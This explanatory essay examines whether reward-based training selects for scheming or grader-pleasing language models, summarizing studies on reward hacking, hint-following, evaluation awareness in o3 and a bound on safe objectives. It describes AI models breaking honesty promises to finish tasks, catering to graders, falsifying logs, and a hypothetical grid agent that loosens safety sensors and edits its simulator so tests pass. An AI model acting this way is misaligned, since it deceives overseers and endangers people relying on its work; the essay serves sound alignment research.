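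The same is true of supervised training. Two models that give the same probabilities to every token in the training text have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them. Their gradients may differ, since their parameters do, but each gradient only shows how to predict the text better. The gradient works against a hidden motive only if the motive makes the predictions worse.

Pope and Belrose's argument about secret plans therefore works if plotting lowers the model's score. If plotting distracts the model enough to lower its pass rate from 90% to 89%, about 1,240 rounds of selection would reduce the odds of plotting from even to one in a million. If plotting doesn't affect the score, the reward doesn't lead gradient descent to remove it. Plotting can even raise the score, because doing well on every task can help a model keep its goals until training ends.

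When the reward doesn't distinguish between motives, the one a model ends up with depends on how likely each was to begin with and on chance. Some researchers expect training to produce schemers, models that behave well in training to further their own goals, because very many goals would give a model a reason to scheme. Belrose and Pope reject this inference from the number of goals in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Good scores can't settle the question because both sides expect them.

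An essay on the blog Cold Takes instead argues that the scores won't be equal. Graders are biased and make mistakes, so a powerful model can score higher by catering to the grader than by being straightforwardly honest. According to the essay, anyone who expects such a model not to do this is claiming to know a particular way gradient descent falls short. This argument belongs in the upper rows of the table. It depends on a real difference in reward and on the model encountering the higher-scoring behavior often enough for training to reinforce it.

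Dense supervision does help when behavior differs along the way but ends in the same score. A programmer's demonstration of the billing repair contains the search for the fault and the corrected line. A model that tends to open the test file and copy the totals would give the programmer's tokens too little probability, and the loss would correct it at each of those points. The outcome reward is the same for both routes if both pass. A thin signal therefore leaves more kinds of cheating uncorrected, although neither signal can detect a motive that never affects the output. Extra feedback also has to measure the right thing, since the scores for single steps taught a model to write endless solutions.

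### Following the wrong hint

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows how quickly a shortcut can spread when the reward is perfectly accurate. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters answered arithmetic questions with four answer options and a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The researchers rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. After 100 updates, they tested whether the model would change its answer to match a wrong hint.

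Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 25% or 10% of the time, or with no hints, hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Following hints that are right half the time doubles its pass rate, an advantage of 1 bit per round of selection over guessing. Hints that are right 25% of the time give no advantage, and less accurate hints lower the pass rate. A model that could solve the problems reliably would gain nothing from hints that are right only half the time.

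Training the model on the correct letter would still give it a reason to use the hints. For a model that can't do the sum, the four options are equally likely and the average loss is 2 bits. If it learns that the hint is right half the time, it can reduce that loss to 1.79 bits. A worked calculation would be more useful because it shows how to get the answer without the hint. The problem in this case was that the hint predicted the correct answer throughout training, more than the number of bits.

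### Why varied tasks may favor reward-seeking

A model could learn a separate trick for each kind of task and never think about its grader. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when a model would reason about the reward instead. In the toy model, each attempt either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and skill at each approach improves as that approach is used. On a single kind of task, reasoning about the reward takes over if it starts out more successful or improves quickly enough to catch up.

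Practice on one kind of task can also help on others. Asking what the grader wants may be useful on almost every task, while a trick for reading dates helps only on tasks with dates. Suppose a model trains on 50 kinds of task for ten rounds each. A trick that helps on only one kind and adds 0.58 bits per round gains 5.8 bits in total. A general habit that adds only 0.1 bits per round gains 50 bits on every task if practice on each task carries over fully to the others, and about 11 bits if only a fifth carries over.

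The simulations in *Physics of RL* gave a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning was at the start, the more kinds of task training had to include before it became dominant. This held only if reasoning about the reward improved performance on average and carried over to new tasks at least as well as the direct skills did.

The post warns against taking the details too seriously. Its toy model sorts attempts into two clean types and assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help attempts that involve thinking about the reward. One reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over well to other tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favor general skills as well as general ways of gaming. The model's result depends on how much better one way of working scores, how fast it improves and how widely it applies. The model doesn't include the amount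 of information per episode.

### Do models side with the grader?

Researchers can tell whether a model works for its grader or for its users only when the two prefer different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents didn't describe how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

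The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what it had learned about the grader.

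| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. If each belief is equally likely, knowing which one the model holds gives 0.02 bits about what the early version will do and 0.50 bits about what the late version will do. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. Their preference between other parties, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little.

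These figures describe unfinished models on particular tasks. The documents also made the early version more honest whichever belief they taught, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other feature of the documents favored one party. But a general effect of reading about honesty wouldn't explain a 78-percentage-point gap between two copies of the same model.

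Thinking about the grader can also raise the score directly, which is the kind of advantage the selection arithmetic depends on. Højmark and colleagues cite results from Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5's internal activity increasingly distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were hard to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

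In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that o3 also reasoned more about how tasks were scored and monitored as its reinforcement learning went on. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which it said it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared on a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

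Later training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of attempts between the end of that reinforcement learning and release. Visible reasoning about scoring and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The scores would be the same whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its other reasons, both of which OpenAI says are possible.

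In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues argue that this happens because such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. Instructions that permit the cheating during training reduce the misbehavior elsewhere, because the rewarded behavior no longer conflicts with what the developer asked for, but they don't prevent it completely.

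Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted their behavior towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. OpenAI, however, found no misaligned behavior when it gave its o3 versions some of the tests from the Anthropic study. Successful cheating had also stayed very rare in that part of o3's training. So a model can think a great deal about its grader without becoming generally malicious, and practice in cheating may do more of the damage.

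These studies show that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning. They don't show that the small number of bits is the cause, because none of them compared a single final score with denser feedback on the same tasks.

### How many bits would a safe objective need?

The information a model receives from a reward is different from the information developers put into it. Suppose ten tests decide whether a billing repair passes. A model that receives a million verdicts from those tests can keep learning about the tests, but by the data-processing inequality, the verdicts can't contain more information about what the developers want than the tests do.

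*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable AI can pursue it safely. It studies objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety sensors shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The next outage may be a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, because it wouldn't be competent enough to get its changes accepted.

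Their main theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information between the true objective *r*\* and the objective the AI pursues, *r̂*:

*I*(*r*\*;*r̂*) ≥ (1/*a*) · *D*(*s*‖*u*).

Here *s* is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and *u* is slightly above the average value when a capable AI pursues an objective unrelated to people's wishes. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between yes/no events with probabilities *s* and *u*, and it is large when safe outcomes are rare. The attainability *a* is the best chance an AI that fully understands its surroundings has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the surroundings it might face.

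Suppose *s* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001, which makes *D* about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits about what people want. The factor of a million is there because the developers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so their objective has to rank a safe outcome above the unsafe ones in each situation that might arise, like a contingency plan with a million entries. A person's choice between two options provides at most one bit, so developers who learn the objective from such choices need at least 4 million of them.

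The figure for the coding agent is much larger. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe course of events might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of them. No company could supply that much information.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. It also assumes that the AI fully understands its surroundings and finds the best way to pursue its objective. A second theorem assumes that the AI generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. If the AI could reach the most likely group one time in a thousand, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 4,000, which would fit in a few paragraphs of text. Marklund and colleagues expect similar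 outcomes to be about equally attainable, in which case grouping them would barely lower the minimum.

People and language models generalize between very different kinds of harm, so the assumption of independence probably makes the minimum too high. A language model grader can also draw on what it learned from trillions of tokens of human text. But it has to apply that knowledge correctly to situations that a more capable AI has created, perhaps to get a good grade.

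Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some objective containing only a few bits about people's wishes improves on uninformed behavior, provided that the AI optimizes weakly enough to stay close to that behavior. Developers similarly limit optimization when they penalize a model for moving far from its pretrained version or stop training early. A thin signal is therefore most dangerous under strong optimization, because the model is better able to find outcomes that the objective ranks too highly.

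### The employee who works to the review

The manager in the insurance office also sees results but not motives. If he rates an employee by the number of claims she settles, she can raise her rating by working faster or by taking the easy claims and leaving the difficult ones to colleagues. Both methods earn the same rating if they produce the same total. Two employees can also do the same careful work, one for the customers and one for the bonus, and the manager couldn't tell them apart from forty years of ratings. They may behave differently only after he retires and nobody counts the claims.

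Selection for such motives is much weaker in an office because there are few rounds of promotion. Suppose that one new employee in ten cares mainly about ratings, and that 90% of these employees succeed at each of three promotions, compared with 60% of the others. Their share of the employees who remain rises from 10% to 27%. In a model, the same advantage would raise the share from 10% to over 99.99% in 34 rounds.

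But an employee can start gaming an evaluation without rounds of selection, because she can read the rating form on her first day and work out how. A language model can also learn from text what graders reward, and the late version of o3 acted on that information much more than the early version did.

However, the employee has more reasons to resist gaming the evaluation. She meets the customers whose claims she leaves unsettled, and her colleagues notice who takes the easy ones. What she learns from them may discourage her from chasing a higher rating, whereas under policy gradient only the score determines which of a model's responses become more likely.

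Developers have better ways to find out what a model is trying to achieve than managers have with employees. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader and watched what each did. A manager can change the bonus rules and see whether an employee's work changes, but the employee will know that the manager changed them, and there is no second copy of her for comparison.
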